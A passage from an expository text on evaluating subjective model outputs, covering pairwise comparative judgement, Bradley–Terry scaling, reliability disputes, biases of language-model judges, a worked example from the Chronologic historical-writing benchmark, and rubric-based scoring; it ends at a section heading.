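There is some evidence that people judge responses more reliably by comparing them than by categorizing them. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers who sorted students' short answers into categories reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66, while those who compared answers reached 0.80. Accuracy, measured against the researchers' own answers, rose from 73% to 86%. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, since a lucky guess may be more likely in one task than in the other. Short answers are also easier to check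 than the tone of a letter, so the result may not carry over to more subjective criteria. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) argues that researchers have treated the psychology behind the method superficially.

The number of possible pairs among n items is n(n − 1)/2, so four notes make 6 pairs and 100 essays make 4,950. In practice, judges never compare most pairs directly, and the model links those items through others that both were compared with. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, normally asks schools for 20 comparisons per essay. Each comparison covers two essays, so 100 essays take 1,000 comparisons.

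### The dispute over reliability

The usual measure of whether such a scale can be trusted is *scale separation reliability*, which researchers borrowed from educational testing. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives the formula:

reliability = G² / (1 + G²)

G is the estimated true spread of the strengths divided by their typical error. If G is 2, reliability is 0.8. Like the reliability figures discussed earlier, this reliability estimates the share of variation that comes from real differences between items.

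Supporters of comparative judgement have reported very high reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Their method was *adaptive*, meaning that software used earlier results to pair essays of similar quality. This makes sense in principle because a comparison provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when the favourite wins 90% of the time, so an even match provides nearly three times as much information.

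Adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations that produced values above 0.8 from random data, which contained no real differences to measure.

Hamilton and Tawn explain how this can happen. When the software pairs two equally strong essays, one of them has to win. The model then rates the winner even higher because it beat a strong opponent. Enough comparisons would correct the error, but most assessments have too few, so strong essays end up too high and weak ones too low. The reliability formula treats this extra spread as real. If the true spread equals the error, reliability should be 0.5. Tripling the apparent spread without changing the error estimate would raise it to 0.9.

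Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed real data from examiners' comparisons of 150 English essays by 16-year-olds, where the effect was large. The original analysis gave the strengths a standard deviation of 4.65 under adaptive pairing and 1.77 under random pairing. With all the comparisons combined, it was 1.52. The penalty that most studies use reduced the adaptive figure only to 3.76. A different penalty, which in effect adds a fraction of a win and a loss to every possible pair, reduced it to 1.91, or to 1.43 with a stronger setting. But the stronger setting shrank the spread of the randomly paired results too much, so one setting may not suit every pairing schedule.

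The method's supporters have accepted part of the criticism. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* acknowledges a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm. Digital Assess, a platform built around adaptive pairing, made its scheme less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped developing an adaptive scheme.

The criticism applies less strongly to random pairing. Researchers can also check reliability by splitting the judges into two groups, building a scale from each group's comparisons and correlating the two. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies name this and scale separation as the two widely used estimates of reliability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* describes a study in which the two estimates agreed closely.

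Agreement between groups doesn't show that they judged the right thing. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had three groups of judges compare the same 25 essays by language learners and comment on each decision. The comments suggested that some groups' scales assessed the essays more validly than others.

### What comparisons cost

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, measured how many judgements a reliable scale requires. Fifteen experienced markers compared randomly paired English essays. Reliability was 0.38 with four judgements per essay, 0.75 with ten and 0.87 with about 19.

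The study also tried a short graded scale in place of the full mark scheme. Markers gave each essay one level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and one from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. To compare the methods, the researchers checked how well each predicted the same students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
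|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Levels only | 5 | 261 | 0.73 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.74 |

Three quick grades per essay predicted the other mark as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. Each method used a different set of essays, and the differences in correlation between comparison and levels-only marking weren't statistically significant. The times also exclude training, and comparison may need less of it. Even so, the result counts against choosing comparison just because each decision feels easy. Comparison's reputation for reliability probably comes partly from combining many judges' decisions, which an evaluator can also do with grades.

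### Winners that nobody should send

If an evaluator compares only C and D, one of them will win, even though a sensible user would send neither. Likewise, if every note in a batch contained a joke about the death, the Bradley–Terry model would still rank one of them best, with a strength above zero.

One remedy is to include reference notes as anchors. If an anchor is just good enough to send, its strength serves as the pass mark, and its place among the other notes shows how many are acceptable. This works only if judges compare the anchor with enough notes to place it accurately. It also brings back the question of who decided that the anchor was good enough. Another remedy is to let judges mark both responses as good or both as poor.

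### Preferences that run in circles

The Bradley–Terry model puts every response on a single line. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. A group can break this rule even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank notes A, B and C:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values restraint | A | B | C |
| Values warmth | B | C | A |
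| Values humour, dislikes half-measures | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer note A to note B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model would give all three notes the same strength, as it would if everybody found them equally good. An evaluator can catch this by comparing the predicted win rates (50% here) with the observed ones (67%).

As with pass/fail votes, the result can also hide disagreement within the panel. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the model's estimated gap is only 0.4, as if people found the two notes close.

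Language models can also have circular preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports in an appendix that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had them in 10.8% of cases on a set of chatbot answers, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 7.6%. When the models ranked three answers at once, replacing one answer reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the order of the answers.

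### Order effects and irrelevant style

Many language-model judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Evaluators usually show each pair in both orders and count contradictory answers as a tie. This stops the bias from helping either response, but it can't supply a preference where the judge has none, so a judge that always picks the first response will produce only ties.

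Differences in style can also decide a comparison. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content, and asked the judge again. They also repeated the test with the judge scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7.

In a second test, the judges saw pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges were told to assess only the formatting, so the correct result was a tie.

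| Judge | Preference flipped, comparison | Preference flipped, scores | Tie on equal answers, comparison | Tie on equal answers, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on scores. The judges could declare a tie in either format but almost never did in pairwise comparisons.

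The scores may be stable partly because they are insensitive to differences in quality, but that can't fully explain it. When one answer broke some of the formatting instructions, the two larger judges could identify the better answer both by comparing the two and by scoring each one. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced their accuracy in comparisons, especially when that answer had broken only one or two instructions, but hardly affected their scores.

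The bias can also distort a public ranking. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard and made their answers more assertive. The chatbots rose sharply when the ranking used comparisons and much less when it used scores.

All four judges date from 2024, so current models may have different flip rates. The results also need careful interpretation when the criterion is social. Assertiveness is irrelevant to whether an answer uses bullet points, but it matters a lot in a condolence note. If a judge changes its preference because someone has made note A warmer, the change may be correct. The experiment shows that comparison gives differences in style more influence, which helps when style is part of the criterion and hurts otherwise.

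### Unstable winners

Repeating a comparison can also change the winner. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. For each judge, the figure was above 20% on eight pairs, and the highest was 56%. A figure above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

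When the same models scored each answer separately on a 1–10 scale, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that a pairwise winner can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so an ordinary batch would probably give steadier results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, nearly equal answers should also split their comparisons nearly evenly. The instability is useful if an evaluator reports the split, and misleading only if they record a single comparison as a win. Some of the instability may also come from the order of the answers, which varied between runs.

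A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs on average, and even 50 weren't enough for the less stable pairs. Turning off the models' sampling randomness reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

That makes the results more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If a judge picks A over B in all 50 runs, the Bradley–Terry model estimates an infinite gap between their scores, even if the judge preferred A only slightly. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, so an evaluator would learn more from adding judges than from repeating one.

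### Comparing social behaviour

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies pairwise comparison to social skill on a large scale. Its benchmark, SocialArena, gives two language models a situation, such as two former colleagues meeting after one has become much more successful. Each model continues the conversation as one of the characters and writes out what that character is thinking. Human annotators then choose a label: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are poor.

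The annotators do this separately for nine dimensions. Seven cover the character's understanding of mental states, such as emotions, intentions, beliefs and sarcasm. The other two are the overall quality of the thinking and the appropriateness of the behaviour. With such labels, a judge of the condolence notes might mark A and B "both good" and C and D "both poor". The benchmark ranks models with Elo ratings, a chess system that uses much the same formula as Bradley–Terry. An ordinary Elo calculation would treat both labels as the same kind of draw, so an evaluator who wants to know whether responses are acceptable has to report the two labels separately.

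At least three people judged each item. All three chose the same label 39% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing, and all three chose different labels 8% of the time. The researchers discarded the items in that 8%, though some may reflect reasonable disagreement.

Longer responses had almost no advantage, winning 51% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the short format, the detailed criteria and the requirement to justify each choice. Model rankings also changed with the situation. A model that did well in conversations between friends did not necessarily do well in those between a superior and a subordinate, so an overall rating would be a poor guide to which model writes the best note to a manager.

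Language models were poor judges of these conversations. On 152 items labelled by experts, individual human annotators chose the expert label 84% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max did so only 43–45% of the time. Random guessing among four labels would score 25%. But people chose B in about 44% of votes in the full dataset, so if the test items had the same proportions, a judge that always answered B would have done as well as the models.

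Comparison did not clearly help in another test of social judgement. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who reported afterwards how well each conversation went. Language models either scored each conversation from 0 to 10 or chose the more successful of two. The table shows how often their judgements matched the participants' reports when the models worked from transcripts.

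| Judge | Clear pairs, scores | Clear pairs, comparison | General pairs, scores | General pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 73.4% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Always choose the longer transcript | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

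The clear pairs matched a very successful conversation with a very unsuccessful one. The two judges that did worst at comparisons picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. The researchers showed each clear pair in both orders, so this bias pushed their accuracy towards 50%. The other two judges did slightly to moderately better when comparing. On the general pairs, no judge in either format beat simply choosing the longer transcript by more than about five percentage points. The conversations lasted at least 25 minutes, and a judge may find it much easier to keep two short notes in mind.

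Züfle and colleagues suggest a different way to make scores comparable. A new judge first scores 32 anchor conversations that already have human scores. The evaluator then shifts and stretches all the judge's scores so that their average and spread on the anchors match those of the human scores. This takes far fewer readings than a full set of comparisons, but like the rescaling described earlier, it can't correct the judge's ranking.

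### Grading two responses side by side

An evaluator can show a judge two responses together and ask it to grade each one rather than pick a winner. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) did this in *MENLO* with 6,423 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Their criteria included tone and *localized tone*, which is how well an answer suits the culture and expressions of a particular place. Human annotators graded each answer from 1 to 5 and could give both the same grade. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 for tone and 0.83 for localized tone, which is high for subjective criteria, though the annotators had detailed guidelines and had passed a screening test.

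The researchers then had eight language models grade the answers, either one at a time or side by side, and used the grades to determine whether each model had rated the first answer better, worse or equal. Side-by-side grading increased agreement with the human result by at least 10 percentage points for every model. GPT-4.1 improved from 41.7% to 59.2% and o3 from 45.1% to 58.7%. Side-by-side grading also made the grades themselves more accurate, and it helped more than giving the models three graded examples.

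The human annotators had also graded the answers side by side, so the comparison may favour the format that produced the reference grades. 59% is still low when there are three possible results. But the gain appeared in all eight models, and it fits what Tripathi and colleagues found. A second response draws attention to differences, and a judge that has to name a winner lets even a trivial difference decide the result. With separate grades, the judge can notice the difference and still give both responses a 4.

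For condolence notes, the judge could see two notes at once and grade each on the anchored five-point scale. The grades would show which note is better and whether either is fit to send. But a note's grade could still depend on the other note in the pair, since note B may seem restrained next to C and gushing next to A. Whitehouse and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, which doesn't remove this effect. An evaluator could pair each note with several others and average its grades. A note whose grade varies a lot across pairings needs a closer look.

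## A worked case: the Chronologic benchmark's move from pass/fail to partial credit

Chronologic tests whether a language model can write for a social setting that no living reader has known. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language sources published between 1831 and 1930. Each question begins by describing its source, such as a 1903 Theosophical magazine from New York or an 1892 novel set in Alaska. Some questions ask for a fact and others for the missing part of a passage. The hardest, called *generation* questions, ask for something new that could have appeared in the source, such as a line of dialogue for one of its characters. These questions have many good answers and even more that are nearly good.

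### An early trial of pass/fail

The same team had already tried pass/fail verdicts in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025). Three experts each read 120 model-written passages and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced them. After practice and discussion, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time, but because they passed about twice as many passages as they failed, Cohen's kappa was only 0.554. All three found the task difficult. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and they had no clear standard for judging attitudes, such as how ethnocentric a passage should be to seem plausible for its time.

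The verdicts ranked the three models, with pass rates of 48%, 64% and 80%. But nobody could tell how good 80% was, because the experts hadn't judged any real passages. Underwood and colleagues then gave a new group of experts sets of four unlabelled passages and asked them to pick out the real one. The experts chose the real passage 56% of the time and the best model's imitation 30% of the time. Chronologic also compares models' answers with authentic writing.

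### Which questions kept a pass mark

On the pass/fail questions, a judge sees the model's answer and an authentic one without knowing which is which. The judge picks the one that is more accurate for the period and more relevant to the question, or declares a tie if both are accurate and relevant. The model passes if it wins or ties.

To find out where pass/fail judging works, the team gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of answers: one authentic and one *distractor*, which the team knew to be wrong. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the team counted a failure whenever it chose the distractor or declared a tie. If the judge failed more than 25% of the time on a question, that question moved to partial credit. Every generation question also moved, because the team had concluded that many answers to these questions fall between a pass and a fail, even for expert human judges.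 In total, 346 questions moved to partial credit and 520 stayed pass/fail.

On the 520 questions that stayed, the judge failed to reject a known wrong answer in 2.7% of trials. The team measured the opposite error on 72 questions that had two authentic answers. The judge should have called each pair a tie, so any preference was a mistake. But in real scoring, a mistaken preference lowers a model's score only when it goes against the model's answer, so the team halved the observed rate to get 4.2%.

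The 2.7% is probably a little optimistic, because the team used the same kind of trial to remove the questions on which the judge did worst. The routing is also noisy for individual questions, because one authentic answer and four distractors give only eight trials. If the judge's true failure rate on such a question were 40%, there would still be about a 32% chance that it failed no more than twice and the question kept its pass mark.

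At these two error rates, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would score about 86.5%. The rates probably vary by question type, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% on knowledge questions, which would be unlikely if the judge wrongly rejected 4.2% of valid answers there.

### Building a scale for each question

For each partial-credit question, Chronologic assembles five to eight reference answers, some authentic and some distractors. The distractors include passages from other books, imitations written by language models and a few answers that human editors marked as partly valid. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair and chooses the answer that fits the historical context better, with no ties allowed. It uses a human-written rubric that explains what is wrong with each distractor.

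The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the team counts the two results separately instead of treating a contradiction as a tie. Order bias can be severe. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of the pairs.

The team then fits a Bradley–Terry strength to each reference answer and keeps those strengths fixed. To score a new answer, the judge compares it with every reference in both orders, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns it the strength that best fits its wins and losses.

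Using several references of different quality avoids a problem with using only one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by comparing them all with a single reference model, and tried 22 models in that role. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, on about 500 of 750 prompts the strongest reference, o3, beat every other model, so those comparisons couldn't show which of the others was better. The ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.818 with one based on all possible pairs, compared with 0.957 for the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling reference.

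Chronologic's partly valid distractors help fill in the middle of the scale. When a question included one, it beat the model's answer 69% of the time, compared with 20% for distractors taken from other real sources.

### When one group wins every comparison

Authentic answers often beat every distractor, which leaves the distance between the two groups undefined. Suppose a judge compares the four condolence notes in both orders. It prefers A and B to C and D every time, but splits its choices evenly between A and B, and between C and D. The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B one strength and C and D a lower one. Whatever the gap, it can explain the eight results between the groups better by making the gap larger:

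| Gap between the groups | Probability of all eight results |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, even though no single note won all its comparisons. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Ford's 1957 theorem that finite strengths exist only if no group of items has lost every comparison with the rest. More comparisons help only if the weaker group wins one against the rest.

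The usual remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about the strengths that the analyst makes before seeing the results. One simple prior, in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), has the same effect as giving every item two imaginary results, one win and one loss. Hamilton and Tawn describe a version in which the opponent is an imaginary item of average quality and the analyst can count the extra results as fractions of a win and a loss. Applied to the condolence notes, this gives:

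| Imaginary results for each note | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| One win and one loss | 2.0 |
| A quarter of each | 3.2 |
| A tenth of each | 3.9 |

The judge's choices and the order of the notes are the same in every row, but the gap between the groups nearly doubles because the prior sets its size.

Chronologic uses a *weakly informative* prior, which rules out absurdly large differences but otherwise lets the estimates depend on the data. It cites *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008), which argues that very large effects are rare. On that paper's scale, which is also the Bradley–Terry scale, a change of 5 moves a probability from about 1% to 50%, so the paper treats a change of 10 as very unlikely. The assumption is reasonable, but it can't be used to determine how much better an authentic answer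 is than a distractor that never beats it. The Chronologic team says that the estimated strengths are mainly useful for ranking answers and that the distances between them are often poorly calibrated.

### Question 888

One of the benchmark's partial-credit questions draws on *Notes on Sea-coast Defence*, which the US Army engineer J. G. Barnard published in 1861. The model has to write a three-sentence paragraph that could have appeared in the book, explaining what use the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns are and whether rifled guns, which have grooved barrels and shoot more accurately, will replace them.

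The question has six reference answers, so the judge made 30 comparisons to place them. The last column of the table shows each reference's score on the benchmark's scoring curve, which is explained below.

| Reference answer | Strength | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First authentic passage | +4.33 | 0.97 |
| Second authentic passage | +1.40 | 0.72 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5, partly valid | +1.34 | 0.71 |
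| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | 0.16 |
| Passage from an 1873 text | −2.33 | 0.10 |
| Passage from an 1864 text | −3.12 | 0.05 |

According to the rubric, the Claude imitation comes close to the views of an American engineer in 1861 but seems too neatly condensed. The Gemini imitation overstates the certainty that rifled guns will win. The 1873 and 1864 passages are real Victorian prose, but they don't fit this author and occasion. The 1873 passage uses British terms for guns and treats large rifled guns as proven, though they were still in doubt in 1861. The 1864 passage is about attacks on earthworks rather than the defence of a coast.

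GPT-4o's answer said that the two kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". In both orders, it beat the 1864 and 1873 passages and lost to both imitations. The judge gave no reasons, but the team suspects it penalized the closing phrase because the rubric warns against knowing too much about the future.

The answer's strength was −1.65, for which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts about 4.1 wins in 12 comparisons, two with each of six references. It predicts about 1.3 wins against the 1873 passage, 1.6 against the 1864 passage, 1.0 against the Gemini imitation, and hardly any against the other three. The answer actually won 4, assuming it also lost to both authentic passages.

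To turn the strength into a score, the team measures its distance from the average authentic answer:

average authentic strength = (4.33 + 1.40) / 2 = 2.865

distance = −1.65 − 2.865 = −4.515

A logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, then converts the distance into partial credit:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.197 + b × distance)))

The constant 2.197 makes the score exactly 0.90 when the distance is zero. The slope, b, controls how quickly credit falls as an answer moves away from the authentic average. GPT-4o's published score of 0.159 implies a slope of about 0.856:

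2.197 − 0.856 × 4.515 = −1.668

1 / (1 + exp(1.668)) = 0.159

The team estimated the slope by removing reference answers one at a time and scoring each as if a model had written it. They labelled most of these answers as fitting or not fitting the context, and some strong distractors as partly acceptable. Variation among the authentic answers affected the result by far the most.

If only answers as good as the authentic passages passed, the Claude imitation, GPT-4o's answer and the 1864 passage might all score zero, instead of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.05. But the two authentic passages are themselves 2.93 apart, about as far apart as the Claude and Gemini imitations, and the weaker one scores only 0.01 more than the Claude imitation.

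### Checking the order against human readers

To test whether people would rank answers as the benchmark did, the team collected two models' answers to each of 90 questions. Two of six readers judged which answer in each pair fitted better. The two readers agreed with each other on 66.7% of the pairs, and readers agreed with the benchmark's ranking 68.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

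These rates are lower than they would be for a typical batch because the team included extra pairs with similar scores. Agreement rose with the gap between two answers' scores, as it should if the scores measure something people can see. This was the main thing the team wanted to test. When one model's average on the generation questions is 10 points higher than another's, readers prefer its answer about 55% of the time. The team treats gaps of 11 points or more as statistically significant.

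By that standard, the readers' choices can't separate the leading models. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on generation, GPT-6 Astra 71.4, GPT-5.4 68.0, Kimi K3 66.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 60.9, all within 10.8 points of one another. Progress over a longer period is clear, since GPT-4.1 scored 44.0 and GPT-4o 26.0.

The readers' results are good evidence that the judge orders answers roughly as people do, but they don't show that people judge more reliably by comparing answers. In the 2025 trial, experts giving pass/fail verdicts agreed 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.554. When two choices are equally likely, 66.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33. But the later readers saw harder cases, so neither study settles which format is easier for people.

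Nor can the readers' choices confirm the scores themselves, since they show only which answer is better.

### Giving a model the wrong setting

The team also tested whether the scores depend on the social setting. It gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with descriptions of the wrong sources, so that the model might imitate the voice of another author, genre or decade.

| Type of question | Correct description | Wrong description |
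|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 89.9 | 83.7 |
| Generation | 68.0 | 54.3 |
| Knowledge | 93.1 | 85.9 |

Generation scores fell most, by 13.7 points, as they should if those questions depend most on the setting. But GPT-5.4 still scored 10.3 points higher with the wrong descriptions than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones. The questions may reveal much about the setting, and some of the score probably reflects general writing ability. An evaluator could run the same test on condolence notes by telling the assistant that Helen Marsh is an old friend and then scoring the result as a note to a new manager. If the score barely fell, it wouldn't be measuring how well the note fits the relationship.

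### Style on a separate scale

Some differences are too slight for a reader or a general-purpose judge to catch reliably. An 1888 medical textbook says, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model calls the heart's contraction the "primary driver" of blood flow. All the words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

Chronologic measures style with two small models, one trained to estimate when a passage was written and the other to estimate whether a person or a language model wrote it. Even genuine prose from 1880 can look older or newer than it is, so the benchmark ranks each answer's results among those for real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date, rather than turning them directly into a verdict.

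The style scores can differ sharply from the judge's scores for fit. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for matching the period but 23.7 for sounding human. After the team trained GPT-4.1 on a few hundred examples based on period texts, its score for sounding human rose from 11.9 to 88.4, but its generation score rose only from 44.0 to 53.8. The team advises giving the human-sounding score little weight because such training can raise it easily.

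### What the numbers leave uncertain

The team set the score for an average authentic answer at 0.90 to make partial credit roughly comparable with the pass/fail scores. Based on the data alone, the score would have been between 0.33 and 0.65. With the slope unchanged, those lower values would have reduced GPT-4o's score on question 888 from 0.159 to between 0.01 and 0.04. The choice doesn't affect how answers to a question rank, but it affects how much a poor answer lowers a model's average, so it could change which of two models has the higher average.

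The scoring method also makes generation scores look worse compared with scores on other questions. A model that wrote as well as the original authors would score about 90 on generation questions but could approach 100 on knowledge questions. GPT-5.6's 71.7 on generation is therefore closer to the original authors' level than it first appears, and part of the gap between its generation and knowledge scores comes from the scoring method.

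Both judges are Claude models, and a judge may favour its own family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges from all four model families did, giving their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Those models date from 2024, but the problem doesn't seem to be fading. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and judges' preference for their own work was one of only three findings that had grown stronger. The bias isn't universal, though. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge rated its own family's feedback 2.78 percentage points lower than the other judges did.

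The Chronologic team did not score any Claude models and says it would need to validate a different judge first. Some of the risk remains, because Claude wrote some of the distractors. On question 888, Claude Sonnet 5 placed an imitation by Claude Opus 5 almost level with a real passage. Human editors had also marked that imitation as partly valid, so its position may be fair, but a judge from another company could check whether it is.

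The authentic answers come from published writing, which over-represents educated and prosperous people, and about two-thirds of the questions cover the years after 1880. An answer that sounds like a labourer from 1850 might be true to its setting and still be judged worse than an army engineer's prose. Scoring condolence notes against letters from a published collection would have the same problem, because many kind and suitable notes look nothing like the ones people choose to print.

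## Rubrics: breaking a social judgement into scored parts

Chronologic's judge uses a rubric that explains each distractor's faults, but still chooses between whole answers. An evaluator can instead have the judge score each part of an answer separately and add up the scores. The total is finer-grained than a single verdict, and the separate scores show where the answer lost points.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for dimensions such as tone and relevance, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes/no question.

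### From criteria to a total

To build a rubric, an evaluator writes the criteria, decides how the judge will score each one, sets weights and deductions, and chooses a rule for combining the results. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that does this with a language model as the judge. Each line of the rubric can have a yes/no answer, a set of ordered grades (ideally anchored, like the five-point scale above) or unordered categories such as "too brief" and "too long". The judge marks each line in a separate request, so that its impression of one line is less likely to colour the others. The software then calculates:

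score = sum of (mark × weight) / sum of positive weights

Each rubric line gets a mark of 1 for yes or 0 for no, and graded lines also allow values in between. Lines that describe faults have negative weights, and a total below zero counts as zero.

Here is a six-line rubric for the note to Helen Marsh, with the marks for notes C and D.

| Line | Points if yes | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|
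| 1. Makes clear that it concerns her father's death | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Expresses sympathy for her | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Addresses her as a new employee would | +1 | No | Yes |
| 4. Assumes no more closeness than two brief meetings allow | +1 | No | Yes |
| 5. Jokes about her father or his death | −2 | Yes | No |
| 6. Asks her for something | −4 | No | Yes |
| Total out of 6 | | 2 | 2 |

Both notes score 2 out of 6, or 0.33, for different reasons. Note C is too familiar and makes a joke, while note D asks for leave. The user could fix D by deleting its last sentence but would have to rewrite most of C. The totals don't show this difference, so an evaluator should keep the marks for each rubric line.

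Note A scores 6. Note B scores 4 because it uses her first name and offers more closeness than two meetings justify. Adding up the yes/no lines gives a graded total, which puts the four notes in the same order as the earlier 1–5 grades.

The ranking of the notes depends on the weights. Suppose every line were worth one point, and a note earned the points for lines 5 and 6 by avoiding the fault. Note D would score 5 and note B only 4, even though B is only clumsy while D is unsendable. Like the values given to grades, the weights reflect how much the evaluator cares about each fault, so two evaluators could agree on every mark and still rank the notes differently.

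Adding up marks also lets strengths make up for faults. If the rubric had more lines about sympathy and formality, D could recover the 4 points it lost. If a work request should rule out a note whatever its merits, the evaluator needs a veto instead of a deduction, so that any note with a "yes" on line 6 scores zero.

### A cutpoint on every line

Each yes/no line still has its own cutpoint. A judge who finds "I'm here if you ever want to talk" barely acceptable would pass B on line 4 and raise its total from 4 to 5. Line 4 also gives B and C the same fail, although C's "Big hug" goes further.

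A sum of yes/no marks recovers information about degree only if the lines have different cutpoints. For example, if three lines all measure overall fit and have cutpoints at −1, 0 and 0.5, then of the four notes from earlier (latent scores 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.5), A passes three lines, B two, C one and D none. If all three cutpoints were at 0, A and B would pass every line and C and D would fail every line. The rubric would average out some of the judge's random error but, like a single verdict, it wouldn't separate A from B.

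Experts can disagree about what it takes to satisfy a rubric line. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical conversations, includes a case of diabetes with high blood pressure and cardiovascular symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible answer that covered the general clinical direction but left several recommendations broad or implicit. Physicians considered the answer relevant but disagreed about whether it was explicit enough to satisfy lines calling for specific guidance, such as when to seek emergency care.

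Mistakes on individual lines accumulate too. If a judge marks each line correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only 74% of the time. A mistake on line 6 changes the total by four points, compared with one point for line 3, so an evaluator should check the heavily weighted lines most carefully.

Sometimes a judge lacks the facts to mark a line. If the prompt doesn't mention how often the writer has met Marsh, nobody can mark line 4 with confidence. Autorubric allows "cannot assess" as an answer and offers several ways to score it. If the software skips line 4, note B scores 4 out of 5 (0.80), but if it gives the line zero, B scores 4 out of 6 (0.67).

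### Evidence for yes/no lines

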